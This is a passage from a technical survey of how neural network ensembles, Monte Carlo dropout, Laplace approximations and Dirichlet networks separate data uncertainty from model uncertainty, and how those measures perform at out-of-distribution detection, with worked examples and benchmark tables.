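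Networks can also agree on a flat prediction when the uncertainty is all due to missing knowledge. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two types of input, 0 and 1. Every training input is type 0, with a label set by a fair coin flip. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines the label of every type-1 input. For a type-1 input, an ideal learner's total uncertainty is one bit, all of it mutual information between the label and the hidden bit. But networks trained on many problems of this kind can all learn to answer 0.5, the best single prediction. Their disagreement is then zero, so the identity assigns the whole bit to data uncertainty.

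### The same split with other losses

Entropy belongs to one particular way of scoring predictions, the log loss. Let ℓ(p, y) be the loss for predicting p when the true class is y, and let L(p, q) be the average loss when the classes come from the distribution q. A loss is a *proper scoring rule* if predicting q itself makes L(p, q) as small as possible. Hofman and colleagues use any such loss to define three quantities:

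total = (1/M) Σ_m L(p̄, p_m)

data = (1/M) Σ_m L(p_m, p_m)

model = total − data

Total uncertainty is the expected loss from predicting the average of the networks' predictions, assuming each network is equally likely to be right. Data uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain if we knew which network was right before predicting. Model uncertainty is how much that knowledge would reduce the expected loss.

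The log loss, −log p(y), recovers the entropy identity. The *Brier loss* is the squared distance between the prediction and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Its model uncertainty is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. The *zero-one loss* is 1 if the top class is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its total uncertainty is one minus the largest averaged probability, so ranking images by it is the same as ranking them by the ensemble's maximum softmax probability.

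The next table shows each total uncertainty as the sum of data uncertainty and model uncertainty. One of its examples is a blurry image of a cat, for which the networks give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55.

| Image | Log loss (bits) | Brier loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat, fox | 0.29 = 0.29 + 0 | 0.095 = 0.095 + 0 | 0.05 = 0.05 + 0 |
| Silhouette | 1 = 1 + 0 | 0.5 = 0.5 + 0 | 0.5 = 0.5 + 0 |
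| Bus | 1 = 0.29 + 0.71 | 0.5 = 0.095 + 0.405 | 0.5 = 0.05 + 0.45 |
| Blurry cat | 0.81 = 0.64 + 0.17 | 0.375 = 0.295 + 0.08 | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 |

All three losses distinguish the silhouette from the bus. They differ on the blurry cat, where the zero-one loss gives no model uncertainty because both networks favour "cat". Hofman and colleagues argue that the best loss depends on the task, and in their experiments mutual information worked best for OOD detection.

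### Comparing the networks with each other

Mutual information compares each network with the average. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object that this treats the average as if it were the truth. In the bus example, neither network predicts 0.5, so if either of them is right, the average is wrong. They propose to compare every network with every other and average the results:

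K = (1/M²) Σ_m Σ_n KL(p_m ‖ p_n)

This *expected pairwise KL divergence* equals the mutual information plus the average of KL(p̄ ‖ p_m), so it is never smaller than the mutual information. For the bus, K is 0.71 + 1.20 = 1.91 bits. Adding the average entropy of 0.29 bits gives a new total of 2.20 bits. A prediction over two classes has at most one bit of entropy, so this total is no longer the entropy of any prediction.

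K can also be infinite, as Alamri and colleagues note, when one network gives a class zero probability and another does not. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes how to avoid this by measuring each pair with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the average KL divergence of the two predictions from their midpoint, and it always lies between 0 and 1 bit.

Schweighofer and colleagues tested K on ImageNet-O, a set of pictures outside ImageNet's thousand classes. For an ensemble whose members differed only in their last layer, replacing mutual information with K raised AUROC from 0.561 to 0.605. For an ensemble of complete networks, it made almost no difference (0.717 and 0.718). K cannot flag the fox as unfamiliar, because the divergence between identical predictions is zero.

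### Objections to mutual information

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues list properties that a measure of uncertainty should have and argue that the entropy-based measures lack several of them. Their examples concern a learner's belief about θ, the probability of one of two classes.

One of these properties is that model uncertainty should be greatest for a learner who knows nothing, which Wimmer and colleagues represent by spreading belief evenly over all values of θ from 0 to 1. Mutual information is then only 0.28 bits, and average entropy makes up the other 0.72. Mutual information reaches its maximum of one bit when the learner is sure that θ is either 0 or 1 but has no idea which, even though this learner knows that the image is not ambiguous. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict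 between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

This conclusion fairly describes mutual information, but it is less clear that the measure is at fault. Another property on the list is that model uncertainty should rise when belief spreads out while its mean stays the same. The even belief spreads in this way and becomes the either-or belief if each value θ is replaced with 1 with probability θ, and with 0 otherwise. If such spreading must always increase model uncertainty, the either-or belief has to score higher than the even one, so no measure can satisfy both this property and the requirement that the even belief have the maximum in their strict form.

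Wimmer and colleagues also state, mistakenly, that mutual information violates the spreading property. Mutual information equals the average negative entropy of the predictions minus the negative entropy of their mean. Negative entropy is convex, so spreading the predictions around a fixed mean can only raise its average. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, who co-wrote the original criticism, later gave this argument for proper losses in general. The example in the original paper compares two beliefs with different means, 0.7 and 0.5, so it does not test the property.

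A better-founded complaint is that mutual information depends on where the belief lies as well as on how wide it is. It is 0.039 bits for a belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.043 bits for one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85. (Wimmer and colleagues give 0.04 and 0.08, but the second figure is too high.) The effect is stronger near certainty. Two networks that output probabilities of 0.46 and 0.54 have a mutual information of 0.005 bits, while two that output 0.91 and 0.99, which are also 0.08 apart, have 0.028 bits.

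Alamri and colleagues reply that this behaviour comes from the log loss, which penalises small errors in probability more heavily near 0 and 1. The Brier loss gives the same model uncertainty for both pairs, and they show that only quadratic losses of this kind are unaffected by such shifts. In their view, a researcher who wants one of the properties on the list should choose a loss that has it.

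The most serious objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of data uncertainty and model uncertainty. Before any training, an ideal measure would put both total and model uncertainty at their maximum. If the two maximums are equal, data uncertainty must be zero, even if the classes overlap. The entropy identity avoids this contradiction only because mutual information starts well below its maximum. The average entropy is therefore an estimate of data uncertainty from a model that may have learned very little, and it changes as the model learns.

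Wimmer and colleagues showed the effect in experiments with ensembles of ten networks and with a *Laplace approximation*, which samples variations of a single trained network. On CIFAR-10, average entropy fell as the training set grew from 1% to 100% of the images, although the test images were no less ambiguous. When the team shrank the images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed, but the ensembles' mutual information stayed very low. In another test, networks trained on rectangles were given irregular polygons. Total uncertainty rose for both methods, but almost all of the increase was in mutual information for the Laplace approximation, while for the ensemble it was divided between mutual information and average entropy. How much uncertainty counts as model uncertainty thus depends partly on how the predictions were produced.

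Average entropy can also include errors caused by a network that is too simple. Alamri and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on a problem with known class probabilities and a curved boundary between the classes. With one or two hidden units, the networks were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. More training data would not have reduced this excess, so it would normally count as data uncertainty, but it disappeared in larger networks. They recommend stating whether more data, more computation or a more flexible model would reduce an uncertainty.

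Young's example shows why even "more data" is too vague. No number of additional type-0 inputs reveals the hidden bit, but the label of a single type-1 input does. This matters for OOD detection because an unfamiliar input is by definition one that the training distribution doesn't supply. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also argues that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty further data would eventually remove, and can be far off.

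### Why separate the two causes at all

These objections show that the two terms are imperfect estimates. Such estimates are still worth having, because total uncertainty is high for both the silhouette and the bus, which call for different responses. For the silhouette, "cat or dog" is useful information, and a clearer photograph might show which it is. Both labels are wrong for the bus, so the operator should ignore the prediction and perhaps add a class.

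In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) add that data uncertainty is meaningful only for familiar inputs. It describes how often each label would occur for images like the one being classified, and the training distribution contains no images like the bus. They therefore recommend first checking whether an input is familiar, and using softmax entropy to measure ambiguity only if it is.

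The distinction also matters in *active learning*, where an algorithm chooses which images people should label next, because paying for many labels on ambiguous images is wasteful.

The problem is hard to see on common benchmarks because most of their images are clear. To expose it, Mukhoti and colleagues built *Dirty-MNIST*, which mixes ordinary MNIST digits with an equal number of ambiguous ones. They used an image generator to produce each ambiguous digit from a blend of its internal representations of two real digits. They then drew several labels for each image from the class probabilities given by an ensemble of existing classifiers. The full set has 120,000 training images and 20,000 test images.

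They trained three types of network on Dirty-MNIST and tested whether softmax entropy could separate its test images from the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.84 for all three, because the clothing pictures and the ambiguous digits had similar entropies. A score based on the density of the training data in feature space reached 0.999 with one of the networks, but did worse than entropy with another. This is good evidence that ambiguous images interfere with detection by softmax entropy. The comparison did not include mutual information, so it provides no evidence for that score.

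The team tested active learning on a pool of 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, which made the problem much harder. Each method started with 20 labelled digits and added five at a time, up to 300. A single network's accuracy never rose above 50% when images were selected for the highest softmax entropy, but it reached 70% with 240 labels when they were selected for the lowest feature density. An ensemble of three networks did better when images were selected by mutual information than by total uncertainty, and with mutual information it also did far better than the softmax network.

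The gap was smaller when the pool held only ordinary MNIST digits. These are the numbers of labels that each method needed to reach 90% accuracy:

| Images requested | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Highest softmax entropy, one network | 245 |
| Highest total uncertainty, three networks | 185 |
| Lowest feature density, one network | 160 |
| Highest mutual information, three networks | 155 |

The team's method of making ambiguous digits somewhat favours mutual information. They filtered out meaningless images using the mutual information of the existing classifiers, so the ambiguous digits that remained were ones on which networks tend to agree. Real ambiguous images may cause more disagreement, which would make the two kinds of uncertainty harder to separate. The team's data also has 60 ambiguous images for every clear one, which is rare in real collections.

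### Why a single network can rank two inputs the wrong way round

Mukhoti and colleagues also illustrate the problem with an ensemble of five small networks trained on points along a line. The labels were mixed around −4 and 4, and there were no training points between −2 and 2. In this gap, a single network's predictive entropy could be anywhere from low to high. The ensemble's total uncertainty was high both in the gap and where the labels were mixed, while its mutual information was high only in the gap.

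They prove that some misranking of this kind is unavoidable. Let x₁ and x₂ be two inputs with total uncertainties H₁ and H₂ and mutual informations I₁ and I₂. Suppose the totals are similar, differing by at most ε, but the mutual information of x₁ is higher by more than δ, where δ is at least as large as ε. By the entropy identity, the average entropy of the individual predictions is A = H − I for each input, so

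A₁ − A₂ = (H₁ − H₂) − (I₁ − I₂) < ε − δ

The left side is the average, over the networks, of the softmax entropy for x₁ minus the softmax entropy for x₂. This average is below ε − δ, so the difference must be below ε − δ for at least one network. Since ε − δ is zero or negative, that network's softmax entropy is lower for x₁, the input with more model uncertainty.

If the totals differ by at most 0.1 bits and the mutual informations by more than 0.3, for instance, some network's entropy is at least 0.2 bits lower for x₁. With the bus as x₁ and the silhouette as x₂, both networks in the earlier table get the order wrong, since each has an entropy of 0.29 bits for the bus and 1 bit for the silhouette. (Mukhoti and colleagues state the result for any δ and ε, but if δ is smaller than ε, the order need not be reversed.)

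The proof guarantees only that at least one network gets the order wrong, even in a large ensemble. It also applies only to pairs with similar total uncertainty. Most familiar images in a typical benchmark are clear and have low entropy in every network, so an unfamiliar image with a somewhat flat prediction still ranks above them. The result is therefore compatible with the fairly good AUROC of softmax scores on such benchmarks. It concerns mutual information, not unfamiliarity itself, so it matters for detection only when unfamiliar inputs cause more disagreement among the networks.

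### Why total uncertainty can still win

If familiar images are almost never ambiguous, high entropy from any source is a sign of unfamiliarity. Mukhoti and colleagues use this to explain why total uncertainty has sometimes beaten mutual information at OOD detection. Unfamiliar images often make individual networks less confident, even when the networks agree. This loss of confidence raises total uncertainty but not mutual information.

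A small calculation shows when each score is better. Suppose the familiar images consist of clear cats and a share a of silhouettes. Among the unfamiliar images, the networks disagree about half, as with the bus. On another 30% they both say 0.5, and on the remaining 20% they are both confident, as with the fox. Mutual information is positive only for the half that causes disagreement, so its AUROC is 0.75 whatever the value of a. The AUROC of total uncertainty is 0.9 − a/2:

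| Share of familiar images that are ambiguous | Total uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The two scores tie at 30%, which is also the share of unfamiliar images on which both networks output 0.5. In this simplified setting, whatever the shares, total uncertainty detects unfamiliar images better than mutual information does when both networks output 0.5 more often on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, and worse when they do so less often.

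The difference is often small on real benchmarks with few ambiguous images. For ensembles of five Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues report an AUROC on CIFAR-100 of 0.921 for total uncertainty and 0.913 for mutual information. On Tiny ImageNet, mutual information did better, with 0.909 against 0.901. They also list ten papers on uncertainty and OOD detection, only two of which tested mutual information as a detection score.

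## Disagreement among several networks

Calculating mutual information requires several predictions for the same image, but an ordinary classifier gives only one. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Laplace approximations are common ways to get more. They differ in how much computation they require and in how much the predictions each one produces disagree.

### How one image gets several predictions

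A *deep ensemble*, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a set of networks with the same design and the same training data. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on the images in a different order. Many settings of the weights fit the training images about equally well, so the networks end up computing somewhat different functions. At test time, each network classifies each new image separately. Five networks require about five times as much storage as one, and about five times as much computation to train and run.

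*Monte Carlo dropout*, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units at each training step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times and treat each output as a separate prediction.

Suppose the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "dog" is the sum of contributions from four units. Dropout switches off each unit half the time and doubles the contributions of the rest. For a clear cat, every unit contributes 1, so the probability of "cat" is at least 0.88 unless all four units are off, which happens in one pass out of 16. For a bus, two units contribute 3 and two contribute −3. Whenever more units of one kind than the other stay on, the probability of "cat" is above 0.99 or below 0.01, so the passes disagree strongly. But an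 unfamiliar image for which all four units had large contributions of the same sign would get the same label in nearly every pass.

A *Laplace approximation* starts from a trained network and estimates how far its weights could move before it fits the training data noticeably worse. Near the trained weights ŵ, the training loss is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. If the plausibility of w is proportional to exp(−L(w)), the plausible weights follow a normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance Σ = H⁻¹. The weights vary widely in directions where the loss is nearly flat and very little where it is steep. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, contrast this with variational inference, which fits a distribution over the weights directly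 by optimisation.

The last-layer version keeps the body of the network fixed and varies only the final weights. With two classes, let w be the difference between their weight vectors, with mean ŵ and covariance Σ. Each draw of w gives one prediction. Ignoring constants, the gap between the logits is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the feature vector of the input. This gap has mean ŵ · φ(x) and variance φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x). The variance is large when φ(x) points in a direction that was rare among the training images.

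| Method | Training | Computation for one image |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | five networks | five full passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten samples | one network | ten full passes |
| Last-layer Laplace | one network and an estimate of the curvature | one full pass and many cheap draws of the last layer |

A last layer with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has about two million weights. Their full covariance matrix has about four trillion entries, so in practice engineers have to simplify it. A more basic limitation is that the features do not vary between draws. If the network gives a bus the same feature vector as a cat, each draw gives both images the same prediction.

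Both methods that need less computation vary a single trained network, which probably limits how much their predictions can disagree. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured a related effect in small models that predict text one character at a time. They trained one model part of the way, then continued from that point several times with the data in different orders. According to their fitted formula, models that share the first half of their training disagree about 63% less than fully independent models. Ensembles that shared most of their training and then learned only small add-on matrices had a quarter to half the disagreement of full models branched at the same point.

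The pattern is similar for images. In the ImageNet-O test by Schweighofer and colleagues described earlier, mutual information was much worse at detecting unfamiliar images when the ensemble's members differed only in the last layer than when they were complete networks.

Researchers also disagree about whether the spread of an ensemble measures model uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging if the prior over the weights is fitted to the data. Young argues that disagreement reflects the training procedure. If the training objective has a single best solution, networks that train for long enough all reach it and stop disagreeing, even if the data contain little information about unfamiliar inputs. If many solutions are equally good, the amount of disagreement depends on the size of the random starting weights,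 which the engineer chooses. Young accepts that ensemble members can represent Bayesian belief if their starting weights come from the prior and training anchors them to those weights, but most ensembles do not work this way. Under either interpretation, only tests on unfamiliar inputs can show whether the spread is useful for detection.

### Keeping the set of predictions

Mutual information compares each prediction with the average. The credal approach keeps the set of predictions instead, much as some philosophers represent belief about an unknown coin by a set of probabilities. A *credal set* is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. A simple way to build one is to record the lowest and highest probability that any network gives each class:

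L_c = min_m p_m(c) and U_c = max_m p_m(c)

The set then contains every distribution whose probabilities all lie within these bounds. In the first bus example, three networks each gave 0.90 to a different class and 0.05 to each of the other two. The bounds are therefore 0.05 and 0.90 for every class, so the set also includes distributions that no network predicted, such as one third for each class.

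Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared three scores for such sets:

- The *entropy difference* is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest.
- *Maximum mean imprecision* is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of classes. For the bus, it is 0.85.
- The *generalised Hartley measure* depends on how much probability the bounds leave unassigned. For the bus, they guarantee 0.05 to each class and leave 0.85 that could go to any of the three. The score is 0.85 × log₂ 3 = 1.35 bits.

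They also tested three scores that use the networks' separate predictions. The first is mutual information, and the second is label-wise variance, the Brier-loss version of model uncertainty from the previous section. The third, *Wasserstein distance*, is the smallest possible total distance from the networks' predictions to a single prediction.

The six scores behave differently even with two networks and two classes. In this table, the networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for the bus, and 0.95 and 0.55 for the blurry cat:

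| Score | Bus | Blurry cat |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Label-wise variance | 0.405 | 0.08 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Entropy difference | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Generalised Hartley | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The entropy difference barely separates the two images, because both sets run from a nearly certain prediction to a nearly even one. The other two credal scores do separate them, but they don't depend on how many networks make each prediction. If nine networks gave "cat" 0.95 and one gave it 0.05, the bounds would be the same as for an even split, but mutual information would fall from 0.71 to 0.30 bits.

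To compare the six scores fairly, Wang and colleagues calculated them all from the same predictions. These came from deep ensembles of five networks, three kinds of ensemble that need less computation and have four members each, Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes, and a form of variational inference, also with ten passes. The team trained each of these six types of model ten times per setting, and the table gives the average AUROC over all six types. The first two columns are for networks trained on photographs of ships, and the last two are for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

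| Score | Ships from other datasets | Corrupted ship images | House numbers | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.869 | 0.825 | 0.766 | 0.864 |
| Label-wise variance | 0.866 | 0.830 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.882 | 0.851 | 0.817 | 0.873 |
| Entropy difference | 0.852 | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.874 |
| Generalised Hartley | 0.886 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.877 | 0.846 | 0.804 | 0.863 |

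The generalised Hartley measure, a credal score, came first on all four tests, but the choice of score mattered more than the choice between sets and distributions. On house numbers, the Wasserstein distance beat mutual information by 0.052, although both use the separate predictions. The generalised Hartley measure beat the Wasserstein distance by only 0.013. In another test, where the team trained the networks on Fashion-MNIST and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the entropy difference did best, scoring 0.931 against 0.917 for the generalised Hartley measure. The generalised Hartley measure is impractical for ImageNet because it requires a sum over every possible group of classes.

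The six scores performed almost equally well at selective prediction. On CIFAR-10, the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of images rejected was between 0.976 and 0.982 for all of them.

The comparison has limited relevance to OOD detection because the corrupted images show ships of known classes, which most of the field would not count as OOD. It also does not show whether any of the six scores beats softmax confidence or total uncertainty, because all six measure disagreement. It does support the concern about methods that need less compute, because with mutual information as the score, deep ensembles beat Monte Carlo dropout on all four tests, by 0.05 to 0.12.

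### Limits on what disagreement can reveal

Mutual information has a ceiling that depends on the number of networks. With M equally weighted networks, the average p̄(c) includes p_m(c)/M, and the other terms in the average cannot be negative. So p̄(c) is at least p_m(c)/M, and the ratio p_m(c)/p̄(c) is at most M. This gives

KL(p_m ‖ p̄) = Σ_c p_m(c) log(p_m(c)/p̄(c)) ≤ Σ_c p_m(c) log M = log M

Mutual information is the average of these divergences, so it cannot exceed log M either. It reaches log M only if no two networks give any probability to the same class, as when each is certain of a different one. For five networks, the maximum is 2.32 bits, while the entropy of a prediction over ImageNet's thousand classes can reach 9.97 bits. If the total uncertainty exceeds 2.32 bits, part of it must therefore be uncertainty within the individual predictions.

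Small ensembles also tend to underestimate disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues correct for this by multiplying their measures by M/(M − 1), where M is the number of networks. This doubles the measures for two networks and raises them by a quarter for five. The correction is the same for every image, so it changes comparisons between ensembles of different sizes but not the ranking of images within one ensemble.

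A more serious problem for detection is confident agreement, as when both networks called the fox a cat. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) studied what happens to several ReLU networks very far from the training data. They multiply one input feature, such as a measurement from a patient's record, by ever larger numbers and keep the other features fixed. As in the proof by Hein and colleagues, the input eventually enters and stays in one region of each network, where the logits are a linear function z = Vx + a. Ulmer and Cinà assume that V has no zero entries for any of the networks.

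Every logit then goes to plus or minus infinity. The softmax saturates, so further increases in the feature stop changing the predictions. Ulmer and Cinà prove that the maximum softmax probability, the variance of the predictions, the total uncertainty and the mutual information all converge to fixed values.

Those values need not be low. If the logits within each network also change at different rates, each network ends up assigning nearly all its probability to one class. The mutual information is then approximately the entropy of the shares of networks predicting each class. For five networks, it is about 0 bits if they all predict the same class, 0.72 if they split four to one and 2.32 if they all predict different classes. Moving the input further away does not change the shares.

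A last-layer Laplace approximation with two classes behaves similarly. Far from the data, the mean and standard deviation of the logit gap both grow in proportion to distance. If the mean is twice the standard deviation, about 97.7% of draws give one class a probability approaching 1, and the rest do the same for the other class. The mutual information approaches 0.16 bits, which could easily be lower than the value for an ambiguous familiar image.

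Detection can still succeed under the theorem, because the fixed value may be higher than the scores of familiar inputs. On a two-dimensional toy problem, Ulmer and Cinà found that mutual information was lowest near the training data. An ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ had fewer large areas of constant uncertainty. The theorem covers only numerical features that can grow without limit, so, like the earlier result, it does not apply directly to photographs. Its assumption also fails where V has a zero entry, as it did at about 6.3% of the plotted points in one of Ulmer and Cinà's examples. Zero entries can occur when a decision boundary runs parallel to the axis along which the input moves.

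### Whether disagreement is what makes ensembles better

Ensembles often detect unfamiliar inputs better than single networks. The usual explanation is that their members disagree on inputs unlike their training data. But averaging several networks can improve a detector even if their disagreement carries no special information.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested the usual explanation with ten kinds of ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. They split each ensemble's uncertainty into the average uncertainty of its members and the variance between their predictions. As expected, the variance was higher on shifted images than on ordinary test images. But when they compared images with the same average member uncertainty, the variance was almost the same for both groups. Disagreement therefore adds little information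 about whether an image is shifted once the average member uncertainty is known.

The shifted images in this study, such as corrupted pictures and ImageNet pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes, still showed known classes. Xia and Bouganis (2022) examined new classes in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine sets of unfamiliar images. "Near classes" in the table are other ImageNet classes that resemble the training classes.

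| Score | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 | AUROC, near classes | AUROC, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 0.860 | 62.1% | 0.782 | 0.896 |
| Energy, one network | 0.886 | 47.7% | 0.760 | 0.908 |
| Mutual information, five networks | 0.835 | 78.8% | 0.779 | 0.820 |
| Total uncertainty, five networks | 0.882 | 58.0% | 0.797 | 0.911 |
| Average entropy, five networks | 0.881 | 57.5% | 0.798 | 0.917 |
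| Average energy, five networks | 0.902 | 43.4% | 0.776 | 0.924 |

Mutual information did worse than the entropy of a single network, even though it needed five times as much computation. Average entropy does not measure disagreement, yet it did as well as total uncertainty. Xia and Bouganis conclude that an ensemble works like several detectors that make different mistakes, so averaging their scores cancels some of the errors. This explanation suggests averaging the best available single-network score, and average energy did have the best overall result. Average energy was not best on the near classes, where a single network's energy also did worse than its entropy.

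They attribute the poor result for mutual information to the loss of confidence described earlier, which leaves less room for confident disagreement when an unfamiliar image makes every network unsure. The exception, ImageNet-O, supports this explanation. Mutual information was the best score on that dataset, whose makers deliberately chose unfamiliar images that a trained network classified with confidence. Disagreement may therefore be most useful on images where softmax confidence fails, even though it is a poor general detector.

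If much of the benefit comes from better predictions, one larger network might provide it too. Abe and colleagues compared four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network and found nearly the same Brier loss on CIFAR-10. The two approaches also tended to improve predictions on the same images. An ensemble's Brier loss is lower than the average loss of its members by exactly the variance between their predictions, so averaging helps most on images where the members disagree most. If those are mostly images that are hard for a small network, a wider network should improve on them too.

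Ravanbakhsh and colleagues predict that ensembles of language models will eventually outperform single models with the same total number of parameters. In most of their tests, the single model still performed better, although its lead generally shrank as size increased. These tests compared prediction quality, so they do not show whether an ensemble or a single model would be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

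### Disagreement in larger networks

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger networks often disagree less than smaller ones. This is surprising because a network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways. They trained simple networks of many widths on different amounts of MNIST and CIFAR-10 data, using ensembles of ten and Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes. On MNIST, mutual information fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was unexpectedly low for large networks with few training images, which is the "hole" of the title.

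In that region, the CIFAR-10 networks tended to disagree more about familiar images than about unfamiliar house numbers, so mutual information was worse than random guessing at detecting the house numbers. The same happened with small networks trained on many images. Detection worked well with large networks and plenty of data.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests a reason for the decline. Suppose two networks give "cat" a probability of 0.95 and two others give it 0.05. If each of the first two is paired with one of the others, both pairs have an average prediction of 0.5. The mutual information computed across the pairs is then zero, although the four networks disagree as much as before, because the disagreement is now within each pair. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network similarly averages over many parts that would give different answers on their own.

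To show the effect in real ensembles, Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and treated each group's average as one prediction. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, mutual information on images of house numbers fell and detection became somewhat worse. Part of this may be due to the smaller number of groups, since mutual information cannot exceed one bit with two groups but can reach 4.58 bits with 24 separate networks.

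The evidence for hidden disagreement inside a single wide network is more tentative. Kirsch searched one wide MNIST network for ten different subsets of its weights that each still classified digits well. These ten smaller networks disagreed nearly as much as an ensemble of separately trained ones. However, their total uncertainty was worse at detecting Fashion-MNIST images than the original network's softmax entropy.

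Disagreement can fall without making detection worse, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the images. If every score fell by half, AUROC would stay the same. In Kirsch's MNIST experiments, wider networks had lower mutual information on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but detection of Fashion-MNIST improved slightly.

In later work, the effect of size depended on the method. Rosso and colleagues measured mutual information on CIFAR-10 for ResNets with 12 to 60 million parameters. It rose with size under a variational method but stayed roughly flat with Monte Carlo dropout. In vision transformers, a different type of image network, it fell with size. Rosso and colleagues suggest that larger transformers have smoother internal representations, so dropping units changes the predictions less.

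In their November 2026 study, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement among language models declines slowly but steadily as the models grow. Across several public families of models, disagreement was roughly proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between 0.118 and 0.200, so a model ten times larger has 24% to 37% less disagreement. The error that remains after averaging the models, which disagreement cannot measure, fell faster, by an estimated 42% to 53% for the same increase in size. If those estimates are right, disagreement accounts for a growing share of what the models have yet to learn, even as it shrinks. That share depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is in principle. Disagreement was higher on specialised material, such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs, than on ordinary web text, but it also declined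 on specialised material as the models grew.

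## Networks that predict a distribution over class probabilities

An ensemble gives a few points on the triangle of class probabilities. Some networks instead predict a second-order distribution for each image in a single pass. Nearly all of them use the *Dirichlet distribution*, because a short list of numbers describes it completely and the usual measures of uncertainty have exact formulas for it. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) survey these methods under the name *evidential deep learning* in *Prior and Posterior Networks*.

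### The Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter α_c for each class. Its density at the class probabilities π_1, ..., π_K is proportional to

Π_c π_c^(α_c − 1)

The sum of the parameters, α_0, is called the *precision*. The mean probability of class c is α_c/α_0. Doubling every parameter therefore leaves the mean unchanged but concentrates the distribution more tightly around it.

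The parameters behave like counts. If they all equal 1, the distribution is flat, so every set of class probabilities is equally plausible. After N_c observations of class c, Bayes' rule raises the parameter for that class to 1 + N_c. The untossed coin from the first example has parameters (1, 1). One head would make them (2, 1), while 49 heads and 49 tails would make them (50, 50).

Mutual information has the exact formula

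I = Σ_c (α_c/α_0) · [ψ(α_c + 1) − ψ(α_0 + 1) − log(α_c/α_0)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. The bracket therefore shrinks towards zero as the parameters grow. Another common measure is *differential entropy*, which shows how evenly the density covers the triangle and is highest for the flat distribution. The table gives both in nats for three predictions with the same mean.

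| Parameters | Mean | Precision | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) | 0.5, 0.5 | 100 | 0.005 | −1.58 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.193 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.465 | −2.11 |

Parameters below 1 concentrate the density near the corners, so the last row is close to the either-or belief discussed earlier. It is the most uncertain of the three predictions by mutual information and the least uncertain by differential entropy.

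### What ordinary training leaves open

If the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution are the exponentials of a classifier's logits, α_c = exp(z_c), its mean is exp(z_c)/Σ_k exp(z_k), which is the softmax output. Malinin and Gales conclude that an ordinary classifier already predicts the mean of a Dirichlet distribution. However, the precision is not meaningful, because the usual loss depends only on the softmax output, so changing the precision alone does not change the loss.

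Exponentiating the logits 2, 1 and 0 gives the parameters 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to a precision of 11.1. Adding 10 to each logit raises the precision to about 245,000. The logarithm of the precision is log Σ_k exp(z_k), which is the negative of the energy score. An energy-based detector therefore uses the precision of a distribution that the network was not trained to predict.

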